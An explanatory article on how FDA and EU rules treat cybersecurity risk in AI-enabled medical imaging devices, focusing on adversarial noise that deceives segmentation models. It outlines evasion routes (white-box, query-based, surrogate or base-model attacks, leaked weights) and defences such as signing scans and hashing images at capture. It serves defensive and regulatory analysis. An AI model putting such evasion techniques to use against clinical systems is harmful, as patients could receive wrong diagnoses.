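Ordinary safety assessments of medical devices use the probability of a harm and its severity. Historical data can't provide a reliable probability for a deliberate attack, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to rate exploitability instead, meaning how readily an attacker could use a weakness. The FDA issued this guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, in 2023 and revised it in 2025.

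The guidance also advises manufacturers to treat hospital networks as hostile and to assume that an attacker can alter data in transit. A manufacturer who follows this advice can't dismiss adversarial noise by arguing that nobody could reach the scan. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion among the threats to consider. Model evasion means changing an input to deceive a model, so it includes adversarial noise.

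The European Union's Medical Device Regulation defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it requires protection against unauthorised access. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to have suitable measures against adversarial examples.

These rules do not settle whether secret weights count as protection. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that secrecy lowers exploitability by making a white-box attack harder. That argument wouldn't cover attacks that use queries, a surrogate model or the public model the product was derived from. The manufacturer would have to assess each of those attacks separately, along with the chance that the weights leak.

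A high exploitability rating also doesn't mean that an attack is likely. Adversarial noise might be easy to use against a product, yet attackers might ignore it because replacing the mask is easier. The manufacturer would have good reason to fix both weaknesses, and some measures help with both. If the scanner signed every scan and the segmentation software signed every mask, the hospital could detect later changes to either. Signatures would not stop a patch on the camera lens or a dishonest person who controls the signing device.

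### The record of real attacks

In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had not yet appeared in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre where two of them worked, said that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research. This is less certain in late 2026. The accounts of PACS breaches and exposed servers describe access to images, but none reports a scan altered to fool a model.

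Attackers who target hospitals have simpler ways to profit than adversarial noise. Forescout counted 461 public claims of ransomware attacks on healthcare providers between January and August 2026, and another 300 claims by politically motivated hackers. Ransomware gangs announce their attacks because they want payment, whereas someone who uses adversarial noise needs the hospital not to notice. A lack of public cases is therefore weaker evidence that these attacks are rare than it would be for ransomware.

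Hospitals could look for such attacks more directly. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues propose that the imaging device compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each image at capture and store the hash securely. An investigator could later compare it with the hash of the scan that the software received. The comparison would reveal both adversarial noise and an edited tumour, provided the change was made after capture. Without a trustworthy record of the original scan, a hospital that found a bad mask would struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake by the network.
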